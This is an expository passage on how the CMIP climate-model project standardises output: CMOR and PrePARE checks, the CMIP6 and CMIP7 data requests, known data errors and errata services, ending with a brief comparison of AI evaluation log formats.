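The `f` stands for forcing, the influences experimenters impose on the climate, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions. If a centre runs an experiment with two versions of the aerosol data, it can label the runs `f1` and `f2`. CMIP5 labels had no `f`, and the 2009 version of CMOR took the forcing as text instead.

The numbers only distinguish one run from another. Someone who sees `r1i1p1f2` knows that its forcing differs from that in `r1i1p1f1`, but has to look up how. CMIP6 files therefore contain a link to further documentation, built from the institution, model, experiment and run label. The numbers also don't correspond between models, so run `r1` from Beijing has no more in common with another centre's `r1` than with that centre's `r7`.

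### PrePARE, for files that other software wrote

For CMIP6, a centre that preferred to keep its own software for writing netCDF files, instead of using CMOR to write them, could check the files with PrePARE. This program came with CMOR and read the same tables and vocabularies. It was called "CMIP6_Validator" until version 3.2.1. DKRZ reports that participants at a 2016 conference of the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF), the network of archives that distributes CMIP data, discussed which checks files should have to pass before entering the archive. They considered a check of names and directories, together with CMOR's checker, sufficient.

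PrePARE compared the contents of a finished file with the rules. LLNL, the laboratory that develops CMOR, says in the program's documentation that PrePARE accepted only registered institutions, models and experiments. It also checked that the file had all the required global attributes, that the creation date followed the international standard for dates, and that the variable's standard name, units and code for missing values matched the table. According to DKRZ's *PrePARE*, the program also checked file names and paths. LLNL recommended also running the separate CF checker, because a file can satisfy CMIP's lists and still break a CF rule.

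Unlike CMOR, PrePARE could find errors but not fix them. If a file contained temperatures in Celsius, PrePARE would report that the unit was wrong, and the centre would have to convert the data and write the file again. Speed was a concern for archives with many files, and version 3.3.0 cut the time for a check from 2 seconds to 0.1. One build skipped files because of a bug in its file name check, and version 3.7.1 fixed the bug.

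CMOR's developers stopped supporting PrePARE in version 3.12 and removed it in version 3.13, which PCMDI (2025) released in October 2025. For CMIP7, CMIP is using an add-on to a general compliance checker developed outside CMIP, and strongly encourages centres to run it before publishing their data.

### Correct labels on wrong values

CMOR's checks for wrong numbers are modest, and its developers call them "rudimentary". A table can give a range of acceptable values for a variable and another for the global average of its absolute values. The average can reveal errors that the limits on single values miss. For example, the latent heat flux averages roughly 80 watts per square metre over the globe but is close to zero in some places. If a centre passes the flux in kilowatts and declares it as watts, every value will be a thousand times too small. Each could still be an acceptable flux for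 some place on Earth, but the average of 0.08 would fall below any sensible minimum.

That average cannot reveal a sign error, since −80 and 80 have the same size. If the programmer in the example had written `positive="up"` by mistake, CMOR would have left the downward values as they were and labelled them as upward. A limit on single values might catch this error for latent heat, which mostly goes up, but it would be much less useful for sensible heat, which commonly goes either way.

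The newer checker tests the data values more closely. ESGF's *Checks Overview* lists tests for fields with the same value everywhere, data that consist of missing values, and values that are physically impossible or statistically extreme. These tests should catch many gross errors, including some that CMOR would accept if the table gave no limits.

Tests of this kind cannot find a wrong value that looks reasonable. A programmer could pass CMOR the sea surface temperature where the project requires the air temperature 2 metres above the surface. Over much of the ocean the two differ by only a degree or so, and both are in kelvin, on the same grid and within any range that a table could set. A centre could also interpolate badly to a pressure level, or take data from the wrong simulation and label them with the name of a registered experiment. CMOR would write a valid file in each case, and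 PrePARE would have passed it. To find such errors, someone has to compare the data with observations, other models or the centre's original output.

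## How does the CMIP data request decide what each model delivers?

CMOR can write a variable in the right form, but the data request specifies in advance which variables a centre should save. A climate model calculates far more than anyone could store, and a centre that later needs another variable may have to rerun the simulation. Scientists in the MIPs list what they need, a coordinating team merges the lists, and each centre decides how much of the merged list to deliver.

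### From a text table to a database

The request for AMIP in the 1990s fitted into one text table. Juckes and colleagues count 31 fields in it, all monthly means. Seventeen were surface values or totals over the whole depth of the atmosphere, seven gave the atmosphere at two or three pressure levels, and seven were averages around each circle of latitude. The first two phases of CMIP also had about 30 variables. Mackallah, Juckes and colleagues (2026), in *CMIP7 Data Request*, describe how the request grew after that:

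| Phase | Variables | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 143 | 12 |
| CMIP5 | 986 | about 120 |
| CMIP6 | 2,068 | 273 |
| CMIP7, up to July 2026 | 1,968 | 98 |

(The CMIP6 row uses the count by Juckes and colleagues. Mackallah and colleagues count 2,063 variables, and give 294 experiments in one place and 322 in another.)

Much of the growth came from models that simulate more of the climate system in more detail. The CMIP6 request has 50 flows of carbon dioxide, while headline reports on climate change usually give two, from the air into the land and from the air into the ocean. The request has separate flows for fires, grazing, crop harvests and plant respiration. It splits some of these by type of vegetation, and divides plant respiration into roots, stems and leaves.

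Saving every variable as often as possible would take too much storage. On a grid with one-degree cells, a single field has 64,800 values and takes up about a quarter of a megabyte. Monthly near-surface temperature from 1850 to 2014 takes up about half a gigabyte, but saving it every three hours takes about 125 gigabytes. Saving three-hourly temperature at 40 heights would take 5 terabytes for that one variable in a single run. Juckes and colleagues estimated that even the selective CMIP6 request would total 757 terabytes for a model with one-degree cells in the atmosphere and half-degree cells in the ocean.

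Up to CMIP5, the request was essentially a list. CMIP explains on its data request page that a flat list works for simple projects but wastes storage when experiments serve different purposes. For example, some researchers use global model output to drive detailed regional models, which requires frequent data at many heights. Storing such data is wasteful for an experiment that nobody wants to study regionally.

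For CMIP6, the MIPs specified different variables for each experiment. Their first lists were often imprecise, and many overlapped, so the request team and the MIPs revised them several times. The team put the revised lists in a database that people could browse on a website or access through a Python library.

### Three levels of detail

The database describes near-surface air temperature, or `tas`, at three levels. The first covers the physical quantity and gives its title, standard name and unit, but does not specify how often to save the temperature or for which part of the world.

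The second level adds the frequency, region, coordinates and processing. CMIP6 has ten versions of `tas`, with output intervals from a month to less than an hour, and some cover only Antarctica. An entry at this level, such as the `hfls` entry in the CMOR table shown earlier, has enough detail for software to write a file.

At the third level, a MIP requests one of these versions and gives it a priority from 1 (highest) to 3. If two MIPs request monthly global `tas`, the database holds one description of that variable and two requests for it.

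| Level | Name in CMIP6 | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | MIP variable | over 1,200 |
| Quantity at a given frequency, region and processing | CMOR variable | 2,068 |
| One MIP's request for it, with a priority | Request variable | 6,423 |

(A table at the end of the same paper has 6,365 entries at the third level.)

The levels let MIPs share definitions. Slightly more than half of the 2,068 variables have only one request, but one variable has 28. If every MIP had kept its own list, the lists might have described that variable in slightly different ways, and a centre would have had to work out whether the descriptions all meant the same thing.

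Shared definitions also settle questions that a model's builders could reasonably answer differently. Some CMIP6 models simulate ice shelves, thick sheets of ice that flow off the land and float on the sea. In such a model, the coast could be the outer edge of the shelf or the line where the ice lifts off the sea bed. Two centres that chose differently could both correctly label their data as land and still average over different areas. The request counts floating shelves as land for most surface variables. The MIP on ice sheets needed to distinguish grounded ice from floating ice, so its specialist variables have a separate area type for each.

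### Linking variables to experiments and objectives

The database also has to record which variables the MIPs want from which experiments, and why. CMIP5 linked variables only to experiments, but CMIP6 also linked them to scientific objectives, so that a centre could support some of a MIP's aims without delivering the data for all of them.

The 2,068 variables, 273 experiments and 93 objectives give about 52.5 million possible combinations. The request uses more than 350,000 of them, which is under 1 per cent but still too many for people to enter and check one by one.

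The team therefore linked groups of variables, experiments and objectives. If 40 variables from ten experiments serve the same two objectives, one link between the three groups replaces 40 × 10 × 2 = 800 separate entries. The CMIP6 request uses only 411 such links, roughly one for every 850 combinations. A variable can belong to several groups, but each experiment belongs to only one. If a MIP needs data from just some of the experiments in a group, the request links the variables directly to those experiments.

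A link can also limit the number of runs or years. For one set of three-hourly variables from the historical experiment, the MIPs wanted only the years 1960 to 2014. This is a third of the simulated period, so the limit cuts the storage for those variables by two thirds.

On average, the MIPs requested about a quarter of all variables from any one experiment, but about 80 per cent from the historical experiment. Most of the rest came from special configurations, such as a land model running without an atmosphere, or were high-frequency ocean variables needed only for decadal forecasts.

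A centre can sometimes more easily deliver slightly more data than the MIPs request. If one MIP requests a variable at eight pressure levels and another requests it at 23, the centre can save the 23 levels for both. This wastes some space if the first MIP needs the whole simulation and the second needs only a few years. Juckes and colleagues accepted the extra storage because they expected it to be small.

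### What a centre had to deliver in CMIP6

Each centre decides which MIPs to join. Where a MIP has separate data requirements for different objectives, the centre may support only some of them, but it must support at least one. It must deliver all priority-1 variables for every objective it supports, while priority-2 and priority-3 variables are optional. Experiments come in tiers, and only the first tier is compulsory.

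Suppose a centre wants to study how well its model can forecast the next ten years. It joins the Decadal Climate Prediction Project (DCPP), which requests 184 variables and designed nine experiments in tier 1, nine in tier 2 and five in tier 3. If the centre commits to one objective, it has to run the nine tier-1 experiments and save the variables that DCPP gives priority 1 for that objective. It may skip the other 14 experiments.

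DCPP gives priority 3 to `tauv`, the north–south drag of the wind on the surface, so the centre leaves it out. Later, the centre also joins DynVarMIP, which studies how the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere affect each other. DynVarMIP requests 60 variables, all from experiments that other MIPs designed, and gives `tauv` priority 1. The centre now has to save `tauv` wherever DynVarMIP requests it for the objective the centre supports, even though the variable is still optional for DCPP.

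The centre can estimate how much storage it will need before it commits. For the one-degree model described above, DCPP's request comes to about 33 terabytes and DynVarMIP's to about 27, including 23 that no other MIP requests. Meeting both requests in full would therefore take between 56 and 60 terabytes. If the model's cells were half as wide in each direction, most fields would need four times as much space. Many centres did not yet know their final resolution when planning began, so early estimates could be far off.

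A few choices depend on the model itself. Some models can release iceberg meltwater at different depths in the ocean, while many add it only at the surface. A database setting for this determines whether the centre should save a three-dimensional or two-dimensional variable.

An experiment's tier also depends on which MIP is requesting the data. An experiment in tier 2 for the MIP that designed it can be in tier 1 for another MIP that requests data from it. Some experiments are split between tiers. For example, the land experiment `land-ssp126` has one run in tier 1 and two in tier 2.

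In practice, a centre may start from what its model already saves. The developers of E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model, did this for the atmosphere and land in their third version. According to E3SM's *CMIP7 Data Request*, a page of planning notes, they intended to contribute the variables that their model already produced and that CMIP also requested for its basic experiments. For sea ice, they kept the list from their second version. Starting from existing output takes little work, but it misses any requested variable that the model doesn't already save, even a high-priority one.

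### Different sets from different models

This freedom can leave a researcher with only a few models that have all the data a study needs. Suppose 40 models take part in CMIP, 20 of them run a certain tier-2 experiment, and 10 of those save a certain priority-2 variable. A study that needs that variable from that experiment can use only those 10 models. If it also needs a second variable that only half of the centres saved, and centres chose the two variables independently, about 5 models are left.

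The missing models can also distort comparisons. Centres with plenty of staff and storage can save more optional variables, so the five are unlikely to be a random selection of the 40. If their average warming differs from the average of all 40, part of the difference may come from which models are in each group. The files include the model names, so a researcher can calculate both averages over the same five models, but can't recover what the other 35 would have shown.

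Juckes and colleagues defend the arrangement because it gives CMIP a large and representative set of models. A compulsory list of 2,068 variables would exclude many centres, especially new ones, and a list short enough for every centre would leave out most of what the specialised MIPs are meant to study. CMIP6 guaranteed a minimum for each MIP, but had no single short list for all models and experiments.

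### A common core and 46 purposes in CMIP7

CMIP's project office surveyed data producers and users in March 2022. Mackallah and colleagues report that most liked the range of variables in CMIP6 and wanted to keep a formal, machine-readable request. Dissatisfied respondents thought too many variables had priority 1, yet many comments also named important variables that were missing, particularly for the ocean. According to CMIP's data request page, most users also found the request too complex and insufficiently documented. Users wanted more variables, while producers struggled with the existing number, and people disagreed about whether updates should be fewer or more regular.

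Each MIP in CMIP6 ranked variables for its own purposes, so a variable could have priority 1 because one specialised study could not be done without it. A centre that joined many MIPs had to combine all their priority-1 lists.

In July 2023, CMIP's governing panel approved a request in three parts, called Core, Harmonised and Unharmonised. The Core consists of 135 variables that are useful for many kinds of study. CMIP requests 97 of these from every experiment and every run. The other 38 are daily or more frequent and take up more space, so CMIP requests them only where there is a clear reason, and only for some runs and years. (CMIP's guidance for modellers gives the size of the Core as 135 in one section and 131 in another.)

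The Core directly addresses the problem of models delivering different sets of data, although it covers only about 7 per cent of the variables in the request. It also depends on the centres' cooperation. Under the guidance, they should save all requested output "where possible" and prioritise the Core.

The Harmonised part holds most of the request. It replaces the 90 or so objectives of CMIP6 with 46 "Opportunities", each describing a scientific or practical use of the data. An Opportunity lists the experiments and variables the use requires and explains why the result is worth the resources required. One of the 46 represents the Core, and another contains the variables CMIP needs for a rapid evaluation of the new models.

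CMIP recruited five volunteer teams to write these descriptions, one each for the atmosphere, the Earth system, impacts and adaptation, land and land ice, and ocean and sea ice. In CMIP6, the MIPs had sent their requirements directly to the request's developers. The new teams also included people who use climate data for work on farming, health, energy and cities. Ruane's paper on impacts and adaptation, *CMIP7 data request*, reports 13 Opportunities with 539 different variables for that theme alone.

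Variables outside the Core have high, medium or low priority within an Opportunity. High-priority variables are essential to the Opportunity, medium-priority variables would let researchers go further, and low-priority variables would fill gaps or serve more speculative work. The teams could also look up how many centres had published each CMIP6 variable and how often people had downloaded it.

These priorities still apply within each Opportunity separately, so a centre that supports all 46 is asked for the high-priority variables from every one. But the Core now ranks above these priorities, so a centre short of storage can start with the Core, whichever Opportunities it supports.

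The centre gives a Python program its list of Opportunities. The program combines their requests, removes duplicates and lists the variables to save for each experiment. It can also estimate the data volume. Centres that don't want to choose can support every Opportunity.

### What the teams removed and simplified

The database is about as large as before, with 1,968 variables in the July 2026 version. Of these, 530 are new, so roughly 600 from CMIP6 did not carry over. The number of experiments fell from nearly 300 to 98, mainly because this version covers the first stage of CMIP7. The core of that stage is the Assessment Fast Track, a set of 58 experiments that CMIP chose to support the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Mackallah and colleagues expect the total number of experiments to grow again.

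The teams simplified some requests by asking for more data. Centres had told them that saving a variable for only part of a simulation took extra work, so many centres saved it for the whole simulation or left it out. A request for 20 years out of 165 could produce about eight times the expected data or none. In CMIP7, only five Opportunities limit their requests to certain years. The atmosphere team also moved daily and monthly variables from two shorter sets of pressure levels to a common set of 19. These files are larger, but centres have fewer versions to prepare.

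Other discussions concerned variables that users could calculate from existing output. Albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, is reflected radiation divided by incoming radiation, and both are standard variables. Albedo also isn't clearly defined in many models, so a separate variable could confuse users as well as add to the volume of data. Ocean and ice researchers still had good reasons to want it in some cases, such as for ice-covered sea. The teams decided to allow such exceptions if the request included a justification and a precise definition for each.

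CMIP released version 1.0 of the data request in November 2024. Three modelling centres had critical deadlines around version 1.2.2 in July 2025, and centres used the request for production from then on. An update that changes the third part of the four-part version number may disrupt a centre's work, while one that changes only the fourth makes a small correction, such as a clearer description. CMIP had planned three main releases but then published a series of technical updates, the latest being 1.2.2.5 on 17 July 2026.

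### From `Amon.tas` to branded names

CMIP7 also changes the variables' names. In CMIP6, the full name of monthly near-surface temperature was `Amon.tas`, where `Amon` is the table of monthly atmospheric variables. The 44 such tables were named inconsistently. For example, `Amon` gives both the part of the climate system and the frequency, while `3hr` and `day` give only the frequency.

The new "branded" name, `tas_tavg-h2m-hxy-u`, ends with the four-part suffix that CMOR checks. CMIP's guide to the names explains the parts:

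| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `tas` | Near-surface air temperature |
| `tavg` | An average over time |
| `h2m` | 2 metres above the ground |
| `hxy` | A field that varies with latitude and longitude |
| `u` | Unmasked, so not restricted to an area such as land or sea ice |

A program derives these labels from the technical description in the request. For instance, it uses `tavg` if the cell methods contain "time: mean". This helps keep the name and the description consistent, and saves people from inventing an abbreviation for each variable.

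In CMIP7, the first part of a variable's name identifies only the quantity, much as a CF standard name does. CMIP6 had separate short names for temperature (`tas`), its daily maximum (`tasmax`) and its daily maximum over crops (`tasmaxCrop`). All three names now begin with `tas`, and the labels that follow distinguish them. The monthly mean of daily maximum temperatures becomes `tas_tmaxavg-h2m-hxy-u`, and a version restricted to crops ends in `crp` instead of `u`.

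The branded name leaves out the frequency and the region, so daily and monthly means of global near-surface temperature are both named `tas_tavg-h2m-hxy-u`. The request therefore uses a longer name that adds the part of the climate system (`atmos`), the frequency (`mon`) and the region (`glb`), which makes the monthly variable `atmos.tas.tavg-h2m-hxy-u.mon.glb`. According to CMIP's *Global Attributes*, the four labels replace the old table name in file names and directories.

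Centres have spent years building software around the old names, so the database gives both the old and new names. It also assigns CMIP6-style names to variables that are new in CMIP7. A centre can keep using `Amon.tas` internally while preparing its output, but the published files must have the new name.

### Requests outside the common timetable

The Unharmonised part is for MIPs that cannot follow the Fast Track timetable. They would be able to add their own Opportunities and variables if these met the technical rules, without the long consultation that the five teams went through. This would be faster, but CMIP will have to give up some coordination. According to its data request page, combining proposals into fewer Opportunities makes overlaps and gaps easier to find and the request easier to understand. If every MIP writes its own Opportunities, centres may again receive several requests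 for nearly the same thing.

Mackallah and colleagues leave the details open because they depend on funding and on how many groups want to take part. CMIP planned to work them out during 2026. The Core is also untested in practice. When CMIP announced on 4 June 2026 that its archive was ready for CMIP7 data, it was still waiting for the first files.

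## How well did the shared formats work, and what did they leave unsolved?

A researcher can search one archive for near-surface temperature from many CMIP6 models, download it in one format and run the same program on every file. In *Coordinating an operational data distribution network for CMIP6 data*, Petrie, Denvil and colleagues (2021) credit much of this to the format, writing that converting output to a standard form "facilitates the model intercomparison". Their assessment isn't independent, because they helped build the archive, and nobody can rerun CMIP without the format for comparison. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from lists of problems.

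### What researchers did with the archive

The archive grew from about 40 terabytes in CMIP3 to 2 petabytes in CMIP5 and an expected 20 petabytes in CMIP6. Petrie and colleagues attribute the growth to finer grids and to more centres, experiments and variables, so it does not measure the format's success. Large national facilities could keep nearly complete copies of CMIP5, but CMIP6 is so large that few if any will hold all of it. The files are stored at sites around the world, which all describe their data with the same controlled vocabularies, so a user gets the same search results from any site.

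*Comparison of land-surface humidity between observations and CMIP5 models* (Dunn, Willett and colleagues, 2017) tested the models against one set of measurements from 1973 onwards. In the observations, average relative humidity over land rose gradually until 2000 and then fell steeply. None of the models reproduced the observed humidity over the whole period. Because they all failed the same test, the cause is more likely to be something they share, or a problem with the observations, than a fault in a single model.

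CMIP6 also made it easier to check old results. Each dataset has a version date, and each file has a permanent identifier. CAMMAC, a collection of analysis programs, has a function that reads the list of datasets behind a figure in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's sixth report, looks up each one in CMIP6's register of known errors, and groups the errors by variable and severity. For CMIP5, someone would have had to compare the list with a long web page by hand.

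### The format, the experiments and open access

CMIP gave researchers common experiments and open access to results, as well as a common format. Cases where only one of these failed help separate their effects.

Users of the CMIP5 archive could correct a wrong unit themselves, but not an experiment that had been run incorrectly. One experiment simulated a planet covered by ocean, with four times as much carbon dioxide as a control run but the same sea surface temperatures. The team behind NICAM, an atmosphere model, made the sea 4 degrees warmer by mistake and ran the experiment again, according to PCMDI's *CMIP5 Data Issues* (2015), the official list of known errors in the archive. Two versions of the Japanese model MIROC had a much smaller problem, which was that they gave the share of land in each cell as a number between 0 and 1 instead of a percentage. PCMDI told users to multiply by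 100 until the centre corrected the files.

The shared format mainly saves work. Without it, a study of 29 models could need 29 pieces of code like those Schlund and colleagues wrote for five models, and any of them could contain a sign or unit error. With a shared format, each centre converts its output once, and the people who do the conversion know the model. This makes large comparisons practical, though small ones would be possible without the format.

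Open access let outsiders check the results. PCMDI's list credits researchers at the University of Washington, Stockholm University and the Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute, among others, with evidence of errors in models they had not built. The shared format and common experiments also made errors easier to spot. For example, an evaporation map with the wrong sign stands out when maps from other models, for the same experiment and in the same units, all have the opposite sign.

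### Wrong signs, wrong units and guide values

PCMDI posted 55 entries between 19 January and 15 November 2012. Four only linked to lists that the centres kept, and at least ten of the other 51 concerned wrong units, scales or signs. These numbers do not give an error rate, because an entry can cover one file or every file from an experiment, and users mostly notice problems in the variables they use.

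Evaporation from the Norwegian model NorESM1-M was exactly 1,000 times too large, equivalent to about 3 metres of water a day averaged over the globe. Chlorophyll values from the German model MPI-ESM-LR were in milligrams per cubic metre, but the metadata gave the unit as kilograms per cubic metre, as CMIP required. A program that checked only the labels would have accepted those files. Three other models had the sign of evaporation reversed.

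To catch errors of this kind, the CMIP5 data request included guide values for some variables, which are limits on single values and global averages that CMOR can check. Juckes and colleagues explain that the limits were meant to find processing errors, such as a reversed sign or Celsius values labelled as kelvin, and not to judge whether a simulation was realistic. The global average near-surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, so a minimum of 250 kelvin for that average would catch a file in Celsius without ruling out any plausible climate.

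Setting a guide value requires knowing what values are normal, because limits that are too narrow trigger warnings about correct data and limits that are too wide let errors pass. CMIP6 added many quantities that few or no models had reported before, so there were no reliable earlier results for them. The CMIP6 request therefore left some variables without guide values and allowed three levels of confidence for the others. For sea ice cover, the upper limit of 100.001 per cent is "robust", because ice cannot cover more than the whole cell. The extra thousandth allows for rounding.

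### Humidity above 100 per cent

Ruosteenoja, Jylha and colleagues (2019), in *Surface air relative humidities spuriously exceeding 100% in CMIP5 model output*, found that near-surface relative humidity frequently exceeded 100 per cent over polar regions in winter in 17 of the 29 models they examined. Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air as a percentage of the amount at saturation, so it also looks like a quantity with a firm upper limit. They asked the modelling groups why the values exceeded 100 per cent, and the answers suggested several causes.

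One problem was the definition of relative humidity, which can be calculated with respect to liquid water or ice. Air can hold less vapour before it is saturated with respect to ice than with respect to liquid water. At −30 degrees Celsius, air with a relative humidity of 100 per cent with respect to liquid water has a relative humidity of about 134 per cent with respect to ice. Both figures can be correctly labelled "relative humidity" and given in per cent. In other cases, models determined near-surface temperature and moisture inconsistently.

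The remaining cause was calculating relative humidity from monthly averages. This can give values above 100 per cent because the vapour pressure needed for saturation rises faster and faster with temperature. Suppose the air is saturated with respect to ice all month, but spends half the month at −40 °C and half at −20 °C. The vapour pressure is about 13 pascals in the cold half and 103 in the warm half, so it averages 58. At the mean temperature of −30 °C, the saturation pressure is 38 pascals. Dividing 58 by 38 gives a relative humidity of about 153 per cent, although the actual humidity never exceeded 100.

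These errors distorted projections because they shrink as the poles warm. In the model average for a very high emissions scenario, relative humidity over East Antarctica fell by about 10 per cent by the end of the century. When Ruosteenoja and colleagues capped every value at 100 per cent, the fall almost disappeared. The same correction reversed the change in Siberia and northern North America.

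The paper had first appeared in a journal in 2017, and other climate scientists soon objected to the correction. In *Comment on "Surface air relative humidities spuriously exceeding 100% in CMIP5 model output"*, Genthon, Forbes and colleagues (2018) drew on observations from the East Antarctic plateau. They pointed out that humidity above 100 per cent does occur near the surface and that more and more models can simulate it. They wanted modellers to stop capping the values they archive. Ruosteenoja, Jylhä and colleagues (2019), who had proposed the correction, accepted part of this criticism in *Reply to Comment by Genthon et al. on "Surface Air Relative Humidities"*. But they maintained that the largest values in the archive were far above anything observed, and that values at 2 metres were generally much higher than those at the lowest pressure levels.

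The CMIP6 request also has an upper limit of 100.001 per cent for near-surface relative humidity, but the limit is only "suggested". Juckes and colleagues cite the finding that a value of 140 per cent could be real at one place and moment, while many of the high averages in the archive probably came from processing errors. A warning can prompt a centre to check a high value again, but it doesn't show whether the value comes from the simulated weather or from processing, which is why Ruosteenoja and colleagues had to ask the modellers.

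### CMIP6 files that passed the checks

Every CMIP6 file had to pass PrePARE before publication, even if CMOR had written it. DKRZ's *Quality Checks* lists further tests for archived data, such as checking that the recorded dates and coordinates match the files and that the files are not empty.

In *Errata system for CMIP6*, Levavasseur, Denvil and Ben Nasser designed a register for the errors they expected to get through "even with vigilant quality controls". The CMIP5 list of errors had shown why one was necessary. For example, a US modelling centre had uploaded faulty data from several versions of its model on the heat that leaves the top of the atmosphere, which could make it look as if the model did not conserve energy. The centre corrected the data, but faulty copies were still circulating. Users could identify a correct copy only by a comment attached to the variable, and they had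 to read PCMDI's page to know to look for it.

Under the CMIP6 rules, a centre that wants to replace or withdraw a dataset must first register an issue explaining why, in more specific terms than "wrong data". The centre also rates the issue's severity. "Low" covers changes to the files themselves, such as a longer period, and "medium" covers metadata errors that leave the values intact. "High" covers wrong values at single points or on an axis, and "critical" covers errors that undermine the analysis. The register links the issue to the permanent identifier of each affected dataset.

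At first, only the centres could add issues to the ESGF Errata Service. Version 2.0 also accepts proposals from the community, according to ES-DOC's *ESGF Errata Service overview*. Levavasseur and colleagues wrote while the service was still an early test version, so they give no figures for the errors it later recorded.

Other CMIP6 files were correct but still needed work before a program could use them together. The developers of a Python package for this purpose acknowledge the "vast amount of work" behind CMIP's standards. Even so, in cmip6_preprocessing's *Analysis ready CMIP6 data with Pangeo*, they call the output "still quite 'dirty'" for anyone who wants to develop an analysis on one model and then run it on all the others. The package is now called xMIP. xmip's *Tutorial* compares files of dissolved oxygen from three models, which name the dimensions of the same array differently:

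| Dimension | IPSL-CM6A-LR | GFDL-ESM4 | CanESM5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East–west | `x` | `lon` | `i` |
| North–south | `y` | `lat` | `j` |
| Depth | `olevel` | `lev` | `lev` |
| Ends of an interval | `axis_nbounds` | `bnds` | `bnds` |

The difference in names is partly justified, because the GFDL data are on a regular latitude-longitude grid while the other two use their models' own ocean grids. But names can also vary between files from the same model. The xmip code lists 39 alternative names for 11 dimensions and coordinates, including six for the edges of a cell in longitude.

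CF doesn't prescribe such names, so these files don't break its rules. The IPSL file labels its latitudes with the standard name `latitude`, so a program that searches for standard names will find them, but a script that looks for a variable called `lat` may not. Much of this part of xMIP therefore makes up for differences in naming that CF allows and CMIP6 did not fully eliminate.

The package also converts depths to metres, puts longitudes on a scale from 0 to 360 and discards coordinates beyond 1,000 degrees. Some of its corrections are guesses. If the edges of the grid cells vary with time, for instance, the code treats this as a mistake and keeps only the first set. Output from one model, FGOALS-f3-L, has no edges for latitude or longitude, so xMIP can only warn the user.

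It also corrects two errors from the CMIP6 register, both in the metadata of the US model GFDL-CM4. Three of the model's experiments branched off from a longer control run, but their files gave the wrong date for the split. The correct date is day 91,250 of the control run, or 250 years if each year has 365 days. Climate models often drift slowly even when nothing drives them to change, so researchers subtract the matching years of the control run from an experiment. A wrong date makes them subtract the wrong years. PCMDI had reported the same kind of error in many CMIP5 files, from several models, in February 2012.

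Users have organised some corrections themselves. Pangeo, a community that keeps a CMIP6 collection in Google's cloud, gathers error reports through its *Data Errata Form*. It tries to fix small problems before uploading the data or when a user loads the data, and otherwise leaves the affected data out. Researchers then don't each have to make the same repair, but a repaired copy may differ from the official file. Petrie and colleagues also warn that copies outside the official network may be out of date.

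### Delays and volunteers

The common format also took up a lot of time at the modelling centres. The CMIP6 request changed often while centres were setting up their models to save the right variables, and Juckes and colleagues admit that the updates caused "significant delays and inconvenience". Most of the changes came from ambiguities and errors in the MIPs' definitions of experiments and output. The database recorded the changes properly, but centres' settings still went out of date.

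From July 2017, the request team published a trial version before each update so people could check it for mistakes. Juckes and colleagues also recommend that every MIP name a technical expert to work with the team, and estimate early how many simulation years and how much storage it needs. The main problem was that scientists first had to decide exactly what they wanted, which better software would not have solved.

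Petrie and colleagues describe five rehearsals, each about a month long, held in the first half of 2018 to prepare the archive. The sites practised publishing, copying and withdrawing data, and the installation software changed at every stage as they found faults.

*Requirements for a global data infrastructure in support of CMIP6* (Balaji, Taylor and colleagues, 2018) traces much of this organisation to the "explosive growth" of CMIP between its third and fifth phases. That growth led to the WGCM Infrastructure Panel being set up in 2014. The panel wanted to separate decisions about what the system must do from the work of building and running it, and it accepted an obligation to measure costs and benefits. These are hard to compare because centres and infrastructure teams do most of the work, while much of the saving goes to researchers who download the data.

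Many of the people who maintain the system are volunteers. Juckes and colleagues consider parts of CMIP fragile or unsustainable because they lack lasting funding, and call for institutional support for the data requests, standards, documentation and software. In June 2019, the World Meteorological Congress passed a resolution asking member countries to contribute staff, technical resources and money.

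### What a format prevents, exposes and misses

Conversion software can catch an error if the rule is simple enough for a program to check. When E3SM's developers prepared cloud data from the third version of their model, CMOR rejected the file because it contained NaN. They added a step that replaces NaN with CMIP's code for missing data. This ensured that other people's programs could read the gaps, but the developers still had to decide whether those values really were missing.

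A common format makes it quick to compare two sets of data, but many errors stayed hidden until somebody did so. For example, CMIP5 requested the total of liquid water and ice in clouds, and separately the ice alone. Subtracting the ice from the total should give the liquid water, which can't be negative. Researchers found negative values in some regions, and PCMDI lists eight models that had reported only the liquid as the total. EC-EARTH's map of sea surface temperature for January 2005 was also found to be identical to the one for July.

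Valid labels can also mislead users. For each of two NASA GISS models, files from two different control runs shared the run label `r1i1p1`, with a gap of several centuries between the two blocks of years. The file names all followed the rules, but a user who joined the files would have treated the two simulations as one with missing years.

Errors in the simulation itself are the hardest to detect from the files. One experiment was meant to use four times the normal carbon dioxide, but the Japanese model MRI-CGCM3 ran it with the normal amount from 1979 to 2005 and with none after 2006. A related model, MRI-ESM1, used the emissions of several air pollutants meant for ten years later, and then none after 2090. Ozone in the lower atmosphere dropped abruptly by 10 to 30 per cent, but total ozone changed by only 1 to 3 per cent, which a check on the total could easily have missed. PCMDI credits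 a scientist at the institute that ran the models with reporting both errors.

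## What do current formats for AI evaluation results record?

Evaluation frameworks save detailed logs of their runs, but each uses its own format, and a score in a paper or on a leaderboard often comes without a log. In February 2026, researchers launched Every Eval Ever, a schema and public collection for results with or without logs. The collection holds about 230,000 results, enough to show which facts about a run are usually made public.

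### Three frameworks, three logs

Inspect AI, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, writes one file for each run. One part of the file records the task, dataset, model, software versions and generation settings, and another lists the steps for obtaining an answer. The rest includes the average scores and a trace of every test item. HELM divides similar information among four or five files in a directory. The lm-evaluation-harness writes a results file that groups settings and scores by task. It saves prompts and answers in separate files only if the user turns on sample logging.

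Batzner and colleagues, who wrote converters for all three, had to look for the same facts in different places:

| Fact | Inspect AI | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A path, such as `openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini` | An entry in a register of deployments | Part of a comma-separated string of settings |
| Temperature | Generation settings for the run | Settings for each request | Settings for each task |
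| Date of the run | Start time | Times of individual requests | A `date` field |
| Average score | `results` | `stats.json`, which may be absent | `results` |
| Uncertainty | Standard error, as if it were another metric | Standard deviation | Standard error, under a name such as `exact_match_stderr,none` |
| Prompts and answers | `samples` | `scenario_state.json` | Separate files, if the user saved them |

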